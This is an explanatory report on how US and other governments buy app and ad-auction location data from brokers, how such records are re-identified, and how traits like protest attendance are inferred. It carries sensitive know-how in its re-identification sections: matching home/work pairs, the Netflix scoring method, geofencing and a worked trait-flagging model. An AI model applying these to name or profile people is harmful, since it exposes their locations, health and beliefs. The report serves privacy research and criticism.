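# AI Inference over Purchased Commercial Data as a Route to Mass Surveillance

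## How personal data is gathered, sold and bought by governments

Companies collect records of where phones go, which apps people open and what they look at online, and other companies buy those records and resell them, including to governments. US agencies use the term commercially available information (CAI) for data that anyone, including a government agency, can buy or license. The surveillance industry uses the term advertising-based intelligence (ADINT) when the data comes from mobile apps and online advertising. The records usually don't include names, but a buyer can often work out who a person is, and can also make a fair guess at their health, religion or politics. Machine learning lets buyers do this for very many people instead of a handful.

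The sellers are data brokers. *Legal Loopholes and Data for Dollars* (Shenkman, Franklin and colleagues, 2021), a study for the Washington non-profit Center for Democracy & Technology, uses the term for businesses that gather data on people or their devices in order to sell it, without having any direct relationship with those people. Someone who has never dealt with a broker does not know which broker holds their data, so they have no occasion to read its privacy policy or object to it.

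Governments bought personal data from brokers before smartphones existed. Gilmore (2025), in *Law Enforcement’s Use of Commercially Acquired Information*, dates the modern market to the aftermath of the 11 September 2001 attacks, when data companies opened their records to investigators. By fiscal year 2005, the FBI had about $11 million in contracts with brokers, whose main business then was searching public records. Smartphones later added location data to what was on sale. In February 2020, the journalist Byron Tau reported in the *Wall Street Journal* that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had bought access to location data from ordinary apps to track immigrants. According to *Uncovering Webloc* (2026), by the University of Toronto research group Citizen Lab, this was the first confirmation that US agencies bought such data.

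### From a weather app to an analyst

People have a good reason to share their location with Wetter Online, Germany's most popular weather app, because forecasts depend on it. A journalist from the German news site netzpolitik.org found precise positions of the app's users in a free sample from a US broker, Datastream Group. The broker had offered a continuous feed of new locations for about $14,000 a month. The sample covered one day in the summer of 2024 and held 380 million locations from 137 countries. It also held 47 million advertising IDs, the codes that a phone's operating system assigns so that advertisers can recognise the device across apps. According to *New data set reveals 40,000 apps behind location tracking*, none of the app companies that the reporters confronted acknowledged any business with the broker, and Wetter Online did not reply.

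An app's data can reach a broker even if the app maker doesn't sell it to one. This happens in two main ways. One is through software development kits (SDKs), which are pieces of third-party code that an app maker builds into an app to add a function, study its users, show advertisements or earn money from data. An SDK can potentially read whatever the app can read. Citizen Lab's examples of this data include nearby Wi-Fi access points, Bluetooth devices and readings from the gyroscope, which measures how someone is holding the phone. The SDK's owner receives this data and may sell it. One firm whose data reached the US military claimed to collect data from 40 million phones through an SDK in 400 apps, including Muslim prayer apps.

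The other route is real-time bidding (RTB), the automatic auction for an advertising slot. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, described the process in its December 2024 complaint against a Georgia data broker, *In the Matter of Mobilewalla, Inc*. When an app has a slot to fill, code inside it collects data from the phone and sends it to an exchange as a "bid request". The exchange passes the request to companies that might want to advertise. They bid within a fraction of a second, and the winner's advertisement appears, but the losing bidders have also seen the request. The FTC alleged that Mobilewalla kept the contents whether it won or lost, although the exchanges' terms forbade this. The company estimated that about 60% of its consumer data between January 2018 and June 2020 came from auctions. Over the same period, it gathered more than 2 billion advertising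 IDs.

FTC staff have pointed to experts' warnings that few technical controls, if any, stop bidders in the auction from keeping the data they receive. Arielle Garcia, head of the advertising watchdog Check My Ads, told the Committee to Protect Journalists (CPJ) in June 2026 that both kinds of harvesting were "alive and well". The netzpolitik.org team concluded that the Wetter Online data came from auctions. That would explain how an app company could be unaware of a broker that holds its users' locations, because dozens or hundreds of firms see each request and the app company does not deal with most of them.

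Either route yields much the same kind of record. The table shows typical fields, with invented values.

| Field | Invented example | Use to a buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Advertising ID | 1f0c-77ab-… | Joins this record to others from the same phone |
| Time | 14 July 2024, 22:41:07 | Separates nights from working hours |
| Coordinates | 48.13713, 11.57538 | Places the phone on a map |
| App | a weather app | May itself reveal something, as a prayer or dating app does |
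| Device, system, language | Android phone, German | Helps to tell devices apart |
| IP address | 203.0.113.9 | Gives a rough location when GPS is missing |
| Age, gender, interests, purchases | woman, 35–44, gardening | Adds a profile; found mainly in auction data |

The advertising ID is the main way to link a phone's location records. A single record of a phone in a Munich square reveals very little, but a thousand records with the same ID show the owner's movements over time. Owners can break this link by resetting the ID, but there are few other ways to break it.

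Location coordinates vary widely in quality. The broker Gravy Analytics asks for at least five decimal places, which correspond to roughly one metre. But most of the apps in the Datastream sample, including the game Candy Crush and the dating app Grindr, came with rough positions apparently derived from IP addresses. The industry admits that much of the location data on the market is wrong. Citizen Lab argues that this does not matter for targeted surveillance so long as the target's device is in the dataset. That argument seems incomplete, because the target's own records must also be accurate, and an analyst who wants a list of everyone present at a place will pick up strangers whom the data wrongly places there.

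The location data then passes through several companies. Wetter Online was among the apps named in data that hackers obtained from the broker Gravy Analytics, which came to light in January 2025. Gravy does not collect data from phones directly. According to a second complaint of December 2024, the FTC's *In the Matter of Gravy Analytics, Inc.*, it buys from suppliers, who may have bought from other suppliers, and claims to process over 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. Gravy sells to commercial customers. Its subsidiary Venntel gets location data only from Gravy and sells only to public-sector customers, as the FTC explained when it announced the case. Venntel's data also went into Locate X, a search product from another broker, Babel Street. Shenkman and colleagues found that US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought millions of dollars' worth of Babel Street software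 through a Virginia contractor, Panamerica Computers.

These links date from different years. Together they show how data could get from a weather app to a border agency, though they do not prove that any particular German user's record did.

Analysts view the data on a searchable map. CBP ran a pilot with such tools, and *Privacy Threshold Analysis* (2022), an internal review by its parent body, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), confirms that the data came from both SDKs and auctions. CBP used one provider's platform directly and two others that drew on the same data. The provider replaced each advertising ID with a substitute code, but two platforms offered an enhanced version that let users search by the original ID. Venntel also issued substitute codes and sold a tool that converted them back. Venntel's customers could draw a boundary around a place, called a "geofence", and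 collect the codes of phones that had entered it. They could also follow a single phone, with at least three years of history to search.

DHS noted in its review that the data came only from devices and apps that had "opted-in" to sharing location. The FTC disputes that this kind of opting in amounts to consent. One of Gravy's suppliers had shown users a screen headed "Let's get you some cash", which invited them to share their location to find offers at nearby shops. The screen did not mention brokers or the government.

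### Other kinds of data on sale

Brokers also sell data that doesn't come from phones, including data from banks, employers and public records. In July 2020, CBP disclosed in DHS's *Privacy Impact Assessment Update* (2020) that it was using number-plate scans from commercial vendors. These scans can show where a car has been even if the driver left their phone at home.

Browsing histories are also for sale. According to Shenkman and colleagues, the broker Giant Oak acknowledges in its privacy policy that it collects them. In 2021, the French foreign intelligence service, the DGSE, asked legislators for a legal basis to buy browsing data from private companies. France has not enacted an explicit authorisation, according to *Data bought, rights ignored* (2026), a study by the Berlin think tank Interface. The request is good evidence that the DGSE wanted the data, but it does not show that the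 service bought any.

Advertising data can include people's purchases. Citizen Lab lists purchases, habits and interests among the attributes that ad auction sources provide. An agency that acquires auction data for its location coordinates may therefore also get some shopping history.

Location data from phone companies has also ended up on the market. Securus Technologies, which provides telephone services to prisons, bought real-time locations that originated with the major US carriers and passed them to the government. T-Mobile, one of those carriers, said it had not known about this. It had supplied the data to "aggregators", which supplied it to approved service providers, and at some point in that chain the data was used for a different purpose.

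The name of an app can be sensitive on its own. In one of several transfers that the FTC describes under the heading of government purposes, Mobilewalla searched its database for devices on a client's list. The results contained thousands of coordinates and the names of the apps the signals had come from, including two gay dating apps.

### How a state obtains the data

The simplest arrangement is to buy a dataset. Gravy delivers files daily or weekly, and its customers can order by area or period. The buyer has its own copy, covering everyone in the dataset, and can combine it with other files or run its own software on it. The agency must do any sorting the law requires. The US Defense Intelligence Agency, for instance, told Congress in 2021 that its supplier did not separate American locations from foreign ones, and that the agency therefore moved the American ones into a separate database.

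Perhaps more often, an agency licenses a search tool. The vendor has already cleaned and indexed the data, and the agency pays for accounts. The US company Penlink, for example, sells Webloc, which searches location data from apps and advertising. With a licence, a small police department can search the data without the team of data engineers it would otherwise need.

The data behind a licensed tool often stays on the vendor's servers, where an agency can also query it through a programming interface without using the vendor's maps. Between December 2018 and September 2023, according to DHS (2024), a small number of CBP users "queried" data that vendors owned and maintained. A rule that makes an agency list or audit its own databases may not cover a database that it only consults, which is why Interface wants a legal basis for such "mediated" use and an inventory that includes it. An agency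 can still keep copies of the results. By August 2024, CBP had stopped collecting data but was still using the results it had kept.

An agency could also bypass the brokers and join the auctions through a front company. To bid, a company registers with a demand-side platform, the software advertisers use to buy slots, and Interface considers the bar for registering relatively low. Interface says intelligence services may do this but doesn't name one that has. Private surveillance vendors already take part in auctions to collect data, so the technique is feasible.

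A review of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act, which Interface quotes, found that intelligence services also use commercially curated datasets to train models. They use the structure of the whole dataset to build tools and do not search it for individuals. The reviewer expected the practice to grow.

### What analysts do with the records

Re-identification means linking a record without a name to the person it describes. The netzpolitik.org team and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk did this with a Wetter Online user in Lower Bavaria. One day of data was not enough to identify her, so they compared it with other datasets and found the detached house where she lives. She confirmed the data and her use of the app, according to the German technology site Basic Thinking (2025). Some brokers also sell lists that match advertising IDs to names, addresses and phone numbers, which let buyers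 identify people more directly.

Attribute inference means using the information in a record to predict something the record does not include. The Bavarian woman's phone had been at a specialist clinic near her home, which suggests something about her health, though nurses, visitors and couriers go to clinics too. Brokers make such inferences on a large scale. Gravy offered more than 1,100 "audience segments", each a list of advertising IDs for people who supposedly shared a trait. "New Parents/Expecting", for example, included people whose phones had been at birthing or breastfeeding classes. The company claimed to have placed over 250 million IDs in at least one segment.

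Pattern-of-life analysis uses records to reconstruct a person's routine of places, times and contacts. Venntel advertised the method to government customers by showing how it had followed what it called a "VIP Device" for 90 days and worked out the user's "bed down location", workplace and visits to US government buildings.

In practice the three overlap. A phone's overnight location gives an address, the address gives a name, and the name can then be linked to the clinic and everything else. Someone with a map and some patience can do this for one phone, but doing it for millions takes software. The software can apply a rule that a person wrote, such as one that treats any phone inside a church's outline as a churchgoer's, or a rule that a model learned from examples. A learned rule may pick up patterns that nobody would have thought to look for, but it is harder to check.

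### Why buying differs from demanding

In the United States, the rules for government access to personal data can depend on how an agency gets it. Compelled disclosure, in which a legal demand obliges a company to hand over data, may need a warrant. In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court required one for seven days or more of location history from a phone company's cell sites. Agencies hold that they don't need a warrant to buy data, because the broker sells it voluntarily. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 generally bars communications companies from giving customer records to the government without legal process, but it lets them give records other than the contents of messages to private parties, who may then sell them to an agency. Gilmore accepts the agencies' conclusion, on the ground that a lawful purchase is not a "search" under the Constitution.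 Shenkman and colleagues say the purchases evade the protection that *Carpenter* recognised.

The legal argument concerns bought data, which news reports often mix with public posts. Vendors encourage this confusion by selling tools for both together. Penlink sells Webloc as an add-on to Tangles, a tool that searches social media and the web, so one contract can cover both. Babel Street has a similar pair in Babel X, which handles online posts, and Locate X, which uses advertising IDs. DHS's *Privacy Threshold Analysis* of Babel X states that it does not cover Locate X. People who post photographs from a march have chosen to publish them, but they have not chosen to publish the location a weather app records while they are there. Agencies also obscure the difference. Shenkman and colleagues found purchase orders that used "open source" and "publicly available" for information that no member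 of the public could get.

A ban on purchases would not stop an agency from searching records that the state already holds, such as its own border-crossing files or the scans from its own number-plate cameras. Government and commercial records can easily overlap, however. CBP, for example, operates plate readers along the border and also uses vendors' scans.

Court filings sometimes leave it unclear whether the government bought data or obtained it with a warrant. In the prosecutions that followed the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021, the Justice Department told a court that it had location histories for thousands of devices, from Google and from "multiple data aggregation companies". Shenkman and colleagues treat this as a case of brokered data. However, another filing refers to "searches" of ten such companies, a word that would fit the use of a warrant at least as well as a purchase.

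## Re-identifying people in location and consumer records

A record without a name can still match only one person. Someone who knows a few facts about that person can use them to find the record and read everything else in it. Since the 1990s, researchers have measured how few facts this takes. They began with medical and census records and later studied film ratings, purchases and phone locations, which are closer to what brokers sell.

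### Birth dates, postcodes and workplaces

In 1997, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney found the medical records of William Weld, the governor of Massachusetts, in a hospital dataset that contained no names. She matched his ZIP code, birth date and sex in a public voter database to those in the hospital data.

*Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (Sweeney, 2000) uses a voter list to explain why such matches work. The list covered two sexes, five ZIP codes and about 100 years of birth dates, which makes 365,000 possible combinations for only 54,805 voters. If the voters were spread evenly across the combinations, about 86% of them would share theirs with no one else on the list. Sweeney estimated from 1990 census data that sex, ZIP code and birth date were likely to single out 87% of people in the United States, or 216 million out of 248 million. The share falls to 53%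 if the town replaces the ZIP code, and to 18% if the county does, according to the Data Privacy Lab's *Identifiability Project*.

The famous 87% figure may be too high. Golle repeated the analysis with 2000 census data in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* and got 63%.

Adding more attributes quickly makes people easier to identify. In *Estimating the success of re-identifications in incomplete datasets using generative models*, Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2019) trained a statistical model on census samples to learn how common each attribute is and which attributes occur together. The model can then estimate the chance that someone else in the population shares a given combination. It estimated a 77% chance that Sweeney had correctly identified Weld. If the hospital data had also shown that he had five children, the chance would have been 99.8%.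 With 15 demographic attributes, the model estimated that 99.98% of people in Massachusetts would be unique, though nobody actually re-identified them. Commercial files can contain many more than 15 attributes. The broker Experian, for example, sold the software company Alteryx access to a dataset with 248 attributes per household, covering 120 million Americans.

Location records usually contain no birth date, but they show where a phone is at night and during working hours. *On the Anonymity of Home/Work Location Pairs* (Golle and Partridge, 2009) counted how many US workers share the same pair of home and workplace. It used a Census Bureau dataset of 103 million workers in 42 states. The Bureau had replaced the real home addresses with synthetic ones that preserved the overall commuting pattern.

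| How precisely home and workplace are known | Median number of workers with the same pair |
|---|---|
| Census block (in cities, often one city block) | 1 |
| Census tract (about the size of a ZIP code area) | 21 |
| County | 34,980 |

Knowing the blocks where someone lives and works is usually enough to single out that worker, while knowing only the counties reveals little about who they are. People with long or unusual commutes are easier to identify because fewer of their neighbours make the same trip.

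### Film ratings and browsing histories

A list of films can be more distinctive than a birth date, even though it looks harmless by comparison. In 2006, Netflix, then a DVD rental company, removed the names from about 100 million ratings by 480,189 subscribers and published them for a contest to improve its recommendations. In *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008) worked out how much an outsider would need to know to find a particular subscriber in the data.

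Their program started with approximate ratings and dates for a handful of films the subscriber had rated, and scored every record by how well it matched them. Obscure films counted for more, because a match on one rules out more people. The program reported a match only if the best score beat the second best by more than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores. With eight films, two of them completely wrong, and dates up to two weeks off, the researchers could single out 99% of the records. For 68% of the records, two films with dates accurate to within three days were enough.

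Netflix had told subscribers that they probably couldn't reliably find even their own records, partly because it had published only a sample. Narayanan and Shmatikov tested this by deleting the target's record and rerunning their matching program, which usually reported no match instead of choosing somebody else.

To put names to Netflix records, the researchers turned to the Internet Movie Database (IMDb), where people rate films publicly, often under their real names. The site's terms restricted automated collection, so they tested only a few dozen IMDb users. They found two matches, with scores 28 and 15 standard deviations above the next-best candidate's. Nobody confirmed the matches, but gaps that large are very unlikely to be due to chance. One of the two users had strong opinions about *Fahrenheit 9/11* and a documentary on Noam Chomsky, which the researchers took as evidence of his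 politics. The experiment doesn't give a useful estimate of how many subscribers could be identified, because many of the IMDb users may not have been in the Netflix data.

Browsing histories can be easier to link to named people, and more revealing. According to Rocher and colleagues, journalists in 2016 re-identified politicians in a supposedly anonymous dataset of 3 million Germans' browsing histories, uncovering the politicians' medical information and sexual preferences.

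### Phone locations

The best-known result on location comes from *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), in which de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues analyzed fifteen months of phone records for 1.5 million people. Each record gave the hour and the antenna that handled the connection, so it showed only roughly where the phone was. The researchers drew a few of these points at random from one person's trail and checked whether anyone else's trail contained all of them. Four points were enough to single out 95% of people. An observer might get such points from geotagged posts or from seeing the person somewhere.

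The share of people who can be singled out varies by place. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* reports that in phone data from the Chinese city of Shenzhen, four points singled out about 75% of people, and adding more points raised this only to about 80%. Only 37% of the city's users called frequently, against 80% in the US data used for comparison, and a phone that leaves few records is harder to single out. Bought data can be sparse too, because an app that someone opens once a month may produce only a handful of points.

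### How many other people would match

Simple arithmetic shows why four points go so far. Suppose a dataset covers N people, and an analyst knows four places and times for one of them. Let p₁ be the share of people who were also at the first place at that time, p₂ the share for the second, and so on. If the points are independent of one another, the chance that a given stranger matches all four is the product of the shares. There are N − 1 strangers, so the expected number of false matches is:

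**(N − 1) × p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄**

With a million people and four points, each shared by 1% of people, this comes to 999,999 × 0.01⁴, or about 0.01. If the analyst did this for a hundred different people, about one stranger would turn up in total, on average. The table covers other cases, still with 1% of people sharing each point.

| Points known | Expected false matches among 1 million people | Chance that nobody else matches | Expected false matches among 60 million people | Chance that nobody else matches |
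|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | almost 0 | 6,000 | almost 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 37% | 60 | almost 0 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 99% | 0.6 | 55% |
| 5 | 0.0001 | 99.99% | 0.006 | 99.4% |

Going from a million people to 60 million multiplies the number of false matches by 60, but each extra data point divides it by 100, so one more point more than offsets the larger population.

An analyst may also do better than the "nobody else" columns indicate. If the target and one stranger both match, a random choice between them is still right half the time. Rocher and colleagues derive a formula for the chance of choosing the right record, averaged over the possible numbers of false matches. For three points and a million people, the formula gives 63%, provided the target is in the dataset.

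The simple formula's weakness is that it assumes the points are independent. People who were in the same street at 3 a.m. probably live there, and many of them will use the same station at 8 a.m. and the same supermarket on Saturday. A stranger who shares the first point therefore has a much higher than 1% chance of sharing the second. Suppose that 1% of people share the first point, and that 20% of the remaining candidates share each of the three later points. A million people then yield 80 false matches, compared with 0.01 under the simple formula. For typical routines, the formula underestimates the number of false matches and makes people look more distinctive than they are.

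For unusual routines, multiplying the two shares may overestimate how many people match. For example, few people who sleep in one town work in another 100 kilometres away, so the product may be higher than the real number who do both. The commuting data show this pattern, since people who work outside their home area have fewer others with the same home and work areas.

On balance, the first effect seems stronger. Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye (2021), in *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets*, built a model of phone movements and then made parts of it less realistic. The model overstated how many people were unique when they replaced each person's cluster of neighbouring antennas with antennas picked at random from the whole network, and also when they treated all hours, or all of a person's usual places, as equally popular. This is a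 good reason to trust measurements on real trails over the formula.

### Whether a larger crowd hides people

Most of these experiments covered about a million people or fewer, while brokers claim to cover hundreds of millions of devices. Critics argued that the percentages were high because the datasets were small. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a population of roughly 20 million.

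Farzanehfar and colleagues measured how the share of people who are unique in location data changes as the dataset grows. They drew random samples of increasing size from three months of call records for a million people, accurate to about a square kilometre and an hour. Three points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 98% of people in a sample of 100,000 and 93% of the full million. With four points, the share was still 98% at a million.

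They then checked El Emam's method on the same data. The method unrealistically assumes that everyone is either unique or has exactly one double, and they proved that it always gives the lowest possible estimate of uniqueness. With two points, 86% of people were unique in a sample of 200,000. From this, the method predicts that 30% would be unique among a million people, but about 70% were.

They used a model to extrapolate to larger populations, and estimated that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. This is well above the 55% in the table, presumably because far fewer than 1% of people use a given antenna in a given hour. They also calculated a lower bound without the model. The share of unique people falls more and more slowly as the dataset grows, so a straight line that continues the current slope must lie below the true curve. At 60 million people,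 this lower bound is 22% for four points and 87% for five.

The gap between 22% and 93% is wide, and the 93% is based on a single set of phone records. When the researchers varied the model's assumptions about how often people use their phones and how they divide their time between places, the estimate for 20 million people and four points ranged from 43% to 100%. Even 43% is far above El Emam's 1%. Accurate GPS positions from apps are also much more precise than a square kilometre.

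A newer kind of attack identifies people from a profile of their habits, so the analyst's information doesn't have to match any particular record. In 2022, *Expanding the attack surface* tested such an attack on location and grocery shopping data. The attack's accuracy fell only slowly as the number of people grew.

*A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques* (Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye, 2025) is the most general work on how population size affects identification. It presents a rule meant to predict what share of a large population any identification method will match correctly, based on the method's results in a small one. For example, if a method correctly matches 99% of people in a population of 100 and 80% in a population of 1,000, the rule predicts about 21% in a population of 10,000.

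The rule has two parameters. Entropy measures how much identifying information a typical record carries, and the "tail" describes how unevenly people are spread between common and rare combinations. For the world's population at 40 bits of entropy, the share of correct matches can be anywhere from 45% to 99%, depending on the tail. Under an older rule of thumb that uses entropy alone, 33 bits should identify anyone, because 33 bits are enough to give everyone on Earth a unique number. That works only if every combination is equally common.

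The researchers fitted the rule to 476 curves covering data such as demographics, installed apps, shopping baskets, call records, GPS trails and faces. When they predicted results for a population ten times larger than the one measured, the typical error was about 5 percentage points for exact matching of fixed attributes, about 4 for sets of points such as purchases, and about 10 for machine-learning methods that work from imprecise information.

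Methods differ in how well they stay accurate as the population grows. Matching phones by their owners' patterns of contact works well in small groups, but its accuracy declines quickly beyond 100 to 1,000 people, as does that of the deep-learning method the researchers considered for matching writing style. Face recognition declines slowly, and the rule predicts that one photograph of each person would be enough to correctly identify 62% of people among everyone in the world. That prediction deserves little confidence, because it extrapolates from a million faces to 7.5 billion. When the researchers extrapolated by a factor of only 1,000, the typical error for machine-learning methods was 23 points. The rule is more useful for a buyer who has tested a tool on one city and wants to know if it will work on a region.

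### The 3.6 billion locations from Germany

The academic experiments used data from phone companies, census bureaus and film fans. In 2024, reporters from netzpolitik.org and Bayerischer Rundfunk tried to re-identify people in data that was for sale. They reached the Datastream Group, a Florida broker, through Datarade, a Berlin online marketplace that connects buyers with brokers. Datastream, which was also the source of the later one-day sample that contained the Wetter Online users, sent them 3.6 billion locations in Germany as a free preview of a subscription, according to The Record's *US company's geolocation data transaction draws intense scrutiny in Germany*.

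The data covered about two months at the end of 2023 and had around 11 million device identifiers. That averages about 330 points per device, or five or six a day. Real coverage was surely much less even, but the average is far more than the four points that can be enough to re-identify someone.

The reporters simply looked at where a device was at night and during the working day, then searched for the address in the telephone directory and for the workplace on social media. They clearly identified several people, including one who held a senior security post at a federal ministry and another who worked for a German intelligence service. They also found devices in psychiatric clinics, brothels and prisons, according to heise online's *Trade in location data as a security risk*. Anna Wegscheider, a lawyer at HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, warned that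 stalkers could use such movement profiles.

This is strong evidence that an outsider with no legal powers can name people in commercial location data, including people with professional reasons to be careful. It does not show how often such attempts succeed. People with a listed address and a public job are easier to name than an unlisted tenant in a tower block, and several successes among millions of devices do not show which kind of person is more common.

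### From a unique record to a name

A record can be unique in a dataset without revealing whose it is. An analyst who finds the only phone that travels between two buildings still needs another source that connects those buildings to a person. Golle and Partridge acknowledge that such a source may not exist, but their figures assume the worst case, in which it does. The few studies that tried to find names had much lower success rates than the uniqueness figures suggest. In an experiment that Golle and Partridge describe, John Krumm used two weeks of GPS data from the cars of 172 volunteers to locate their homes with a median error of less than 60 metres. When he looked up the addresses in an online directory, he got the right name only slightly more than 5% of the time.

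Schneier (2013) recounts in *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* how Sweeney's team re-identified volunteers for the Personal Genome Project, who had published their DNA data without names. About 579 of the volunteers had given their ZIP code, birth date and sex. The team compared these details with voter rolls and other public records and named 241 of them, or 42%. The project confirmed that 97% of those names were correct, allowing for nicknames.

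These rates depend on the lists available for matching, and those in the data trade are better than an old online phone book. The FTC alleged in its cases against location brokers that companies routinely link advertising IDs to names, so a buyer may not need to work out where anyone lives. Golle and Partridge mention tax records and employment directories as ways to identify a person from their home and workplace, and a government is more likely than a researcher to have these. The share of people who are unique is therefore probably a better guide to the share a state could name than Krumm's 5%, though no study here measured a government's success rate.

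A related objection is that no dataset is complete, so even if only one record fits, it may belong to someone else because the right person is missing from the data. Some statisticians have argued that this gives everyone plausible deniability. Rocher and colleagues answered this argument in 2019 with a model, trained on 1% of a census population, that predicted which records would be unique in the whole population. Of the records it rated more than 95% likely to be unique, about 5% were not. An analyst can therefore judge fairly well which matches to trust, even with a small sample. But the test assumed that the sample was random. Advertising data comes from the users of particular apps, so an analyst would need to correct for that first.

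### Errors in the data

A more serious objection is that much location data is of poor quality. The reporters found that at least some device identifiers and timestamps in the 3.6 billion locations were incorrect, and the true number of devices was probably below 11 million. How much this protects people depends on the kind of error.

Coarse positions, such as those from most apps in the later one-day sample, make people much harder to re-identify. A position accurate only to the nearest city is of little use for finding a home, and judging by Golle and Partridge's county figures, even a home and a workplace together would probably leave thousands of candidates. Someone whose phone appears only in such records is fairly safe from this method, unless a broker has already linked their advertising ID to a name.

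Scattered errors matter much less. The Netflix program succeeded with a quarter of its clues wrong. Identifying someone's home is particularly robust to such errors. A few dozen nights of accurate location data can outweigh many errors, because a phone returns to the same place night after night, while random errors are unlikely to keep pointing to the same wrong house.

The worst errors are in the identifiers. If a supplier attaches one phone's positions to another phone's advertising ID, the combined trail may lead to a real address and a real name but include places that person never visited. The safeguard in the Netflix program would not catch this, because it only checks whether one record stands out from the others. A reporter can check the trail with the person, as the netzpolitik.org team did in Bavaria. An agency can't do this if it wants to keep its interest secret, and software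 that processes a million trails won't contact the people it identifies.

Bad data leads a buyer to identify fewer people correctly and more people wrongly. It does not protect people whose own records are accurate. Someone who fears a government may be worse off if bad data places them at a demonstration they didn't attend than if accurate data shows they were at home.

### Contracts that forbid re-identification

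Brokers can also point to contracts that forbid customers to re-identify anyone. These may deter a company that has a reputation to protect and could be sued. But the broker cannot see whether buyers re-identify people on their own computers, and the people in the data are not parties to the contract. If the FTC's allegations are right, the ad exchanges' terms did not stop Mobilewalla. A contract also does not bind anyone who steals the data, as hackers did from Gravy Analytics.

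A contract clause meant to keep people anonymous is a poor fit for government customers, since investigators often buy location data to find out who was somewhere. Venntel sold both substitute codes and the means to undo them, so it was not relying on its contracts to keep people anonymous.

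## Inferring protest activity and beliefs from bought data

Once an analyst knows who owns a phone, the places it has been may suggest what the owner thinks. Protests are an obvious example, since most people there have come to express an opinion. In June 2020, Mobilewalla, the Georgia broker that kept data from advertising auctions, published a report on people it had found at protests using phone location data.

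### Mobilewalla's report on the George Floyd protests

The report covered protests in Atlanta, Los Angeles, Minneapolis and New York between 29 and 31 May 2020, after police in Minneapolis killed George Floyd. Mobilewalla's chief executive, Anindya Datta, told BuzzFeed News that he and a few employees chose places where they expected protests, including the George Floyd memorial in Minneapolis and Gracie Mansion, the official home of New York's mayor. They then analysed data from the 16,902 phones that had been there.

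Mobilewalla could do this after the event because it kept old locations. The FTC alleges that the company drew "retroactive" geofences around protests and searched its stored data for phones that had been inside them. An analyst can use this method to find people who were not under suspicion at the time of a march. Mobilewalla advertised that it could tell whether someone had attended any political rally in the past five years.

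The company then had to guess who the phones' owners were. In searches around polling places and state capitols, it often found home addresses by checking where phones spent the evening. The same method would give a protester's home city. To help infer race, the company checked which places of worship each phone had visited. In an email that the FTC quotes, an employee wrote, "African-American churches indicate you are likely black". BuzzFeed News reported that the company's software also used device IDs and browsing histories to predict age, race and gender.

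The table combines BuzzFeed News's device counts with the results in Mobilewalla's *New Report Reveals Demographics of Black Lives Matter Protesters* (2020).

| City | Devices | From inside the city | White | Black | Aged 18–34 | Aged 55 or over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 1,866 | 79% | 76% | 18% | 69% | 23% |
| Los Angeles | 4,527 | 90% | 78% | 3% | 66% | 20% |
| Minneapolis | 2,357 | 87% | 85% | 11% | 67% | 23% |
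| New York | 8,152 | 91% | 76% | 13% | 66% | 24% |

The home-city figures are the most believable, because they probably rest on where the phones were overnight. They also roughly match arrest records from 15 cities. The Investigative Reporting Workshop, a US non-profit newsroom, examined those records and found that, of 1,874 arrests with a listed home address, 82% were of people who lived in the metropolitan area where they were arrested. The comparison is loose, because a metropolitan area is larger than a city and the people police arrest may not be typical of a crowd.

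The age figures look wrong. They leave only 8% to 14% for people aged 35 to 54, which would mean that every city had more protesters over 55 than in that age group. That would be unusual for a street protest, so a flaw in the age model seems more likely. The race figures are doubtful too. The charts used the category "Caucasian/Others", so the "white" majority may include people whom the software couldn't place in any other group. The church method would also have no data on people who never go to a place of worship.

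Even accurate figures would not have shown what anyone believed. A geofence picks up residents, reporters, police officers and people waiting for a bus along with the protesters. It also misses many people who were there. Datta said the company had location data for only 30% to 60% of people in a typical US location.

The report named nobody and gave only percentages, but to calculate them Mobilewalla first had to assign a race, an age and a home city to individual phones, so a list of phones must have existed. Datta said the report was for his employees' curiosity, partly about whether outside agitators were driving the protests. He said the company did not plan to tell clients or law enforcement whether a person had attended a protest. The FTC later alleged that Mobilewalla had sold or transferred audience segments for purposes that included identifying and targeting people at rallies and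 protests. The FTC's *Mobilewalla, Inc.; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* (2024) lists protests among the sensitive locations whose data the company may not sell under the proposed settlement.

The technique works on crowds of any political leaning. The Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago describes research that used anonymised, aggregated phone movements to find devices at the rally and riot of 6 January 2021 at the US Capitol. The researchers then studied the communities the devices came from and found that support for Donald Trump was among the factors linked to taking part. This analysis required only the devices' communities, but a buyer of raw data can also see the movements of each device.

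### How a model learns to guess a trait

Mobilewalla's employees wrote the church rule themselves, but a model can learn such a rule from labelled examples. These are people whose trait the analyst already knows, perhaps because they gave their party in a survey. The analyst turns each person's records into features, such as the number of rallies where their phone was recorded. Training software adjusts the weight on each feature until the model's predictions fit the labelled examples as closely as possible. The model can then score everyone else.

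Logistic regression, one of the simplest methods, adds up the weighted features and converts the total into a probability:

**probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−total))**

Suppose a model for identifying protest organisers starts each phone's total at −4, adds 1.5 for each earlier rally the phone was at, and adds 1 if it was regularly at a campaign group's office in the evening. A phone that was at two rallies and regularly at the office has a total of 0, which gives a probability of 50%. A phone with no such visits stays at −4, which gives about 2%. The analyst then chooses a cut-off above which the system flags a person. A lower cut-off finds more of the organisers but also flags more people who aren't organisers.

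Text works the same way once software turns it into numbers. In *Hidden Signals in Language*, Agarwalla and Sayer (2026) did this with comments from Reddit users whose gender, country of origin or personality type they knew. Even simple classifiers often predicted these traits better than a naive guess, although the results varied with the trait and the topic.

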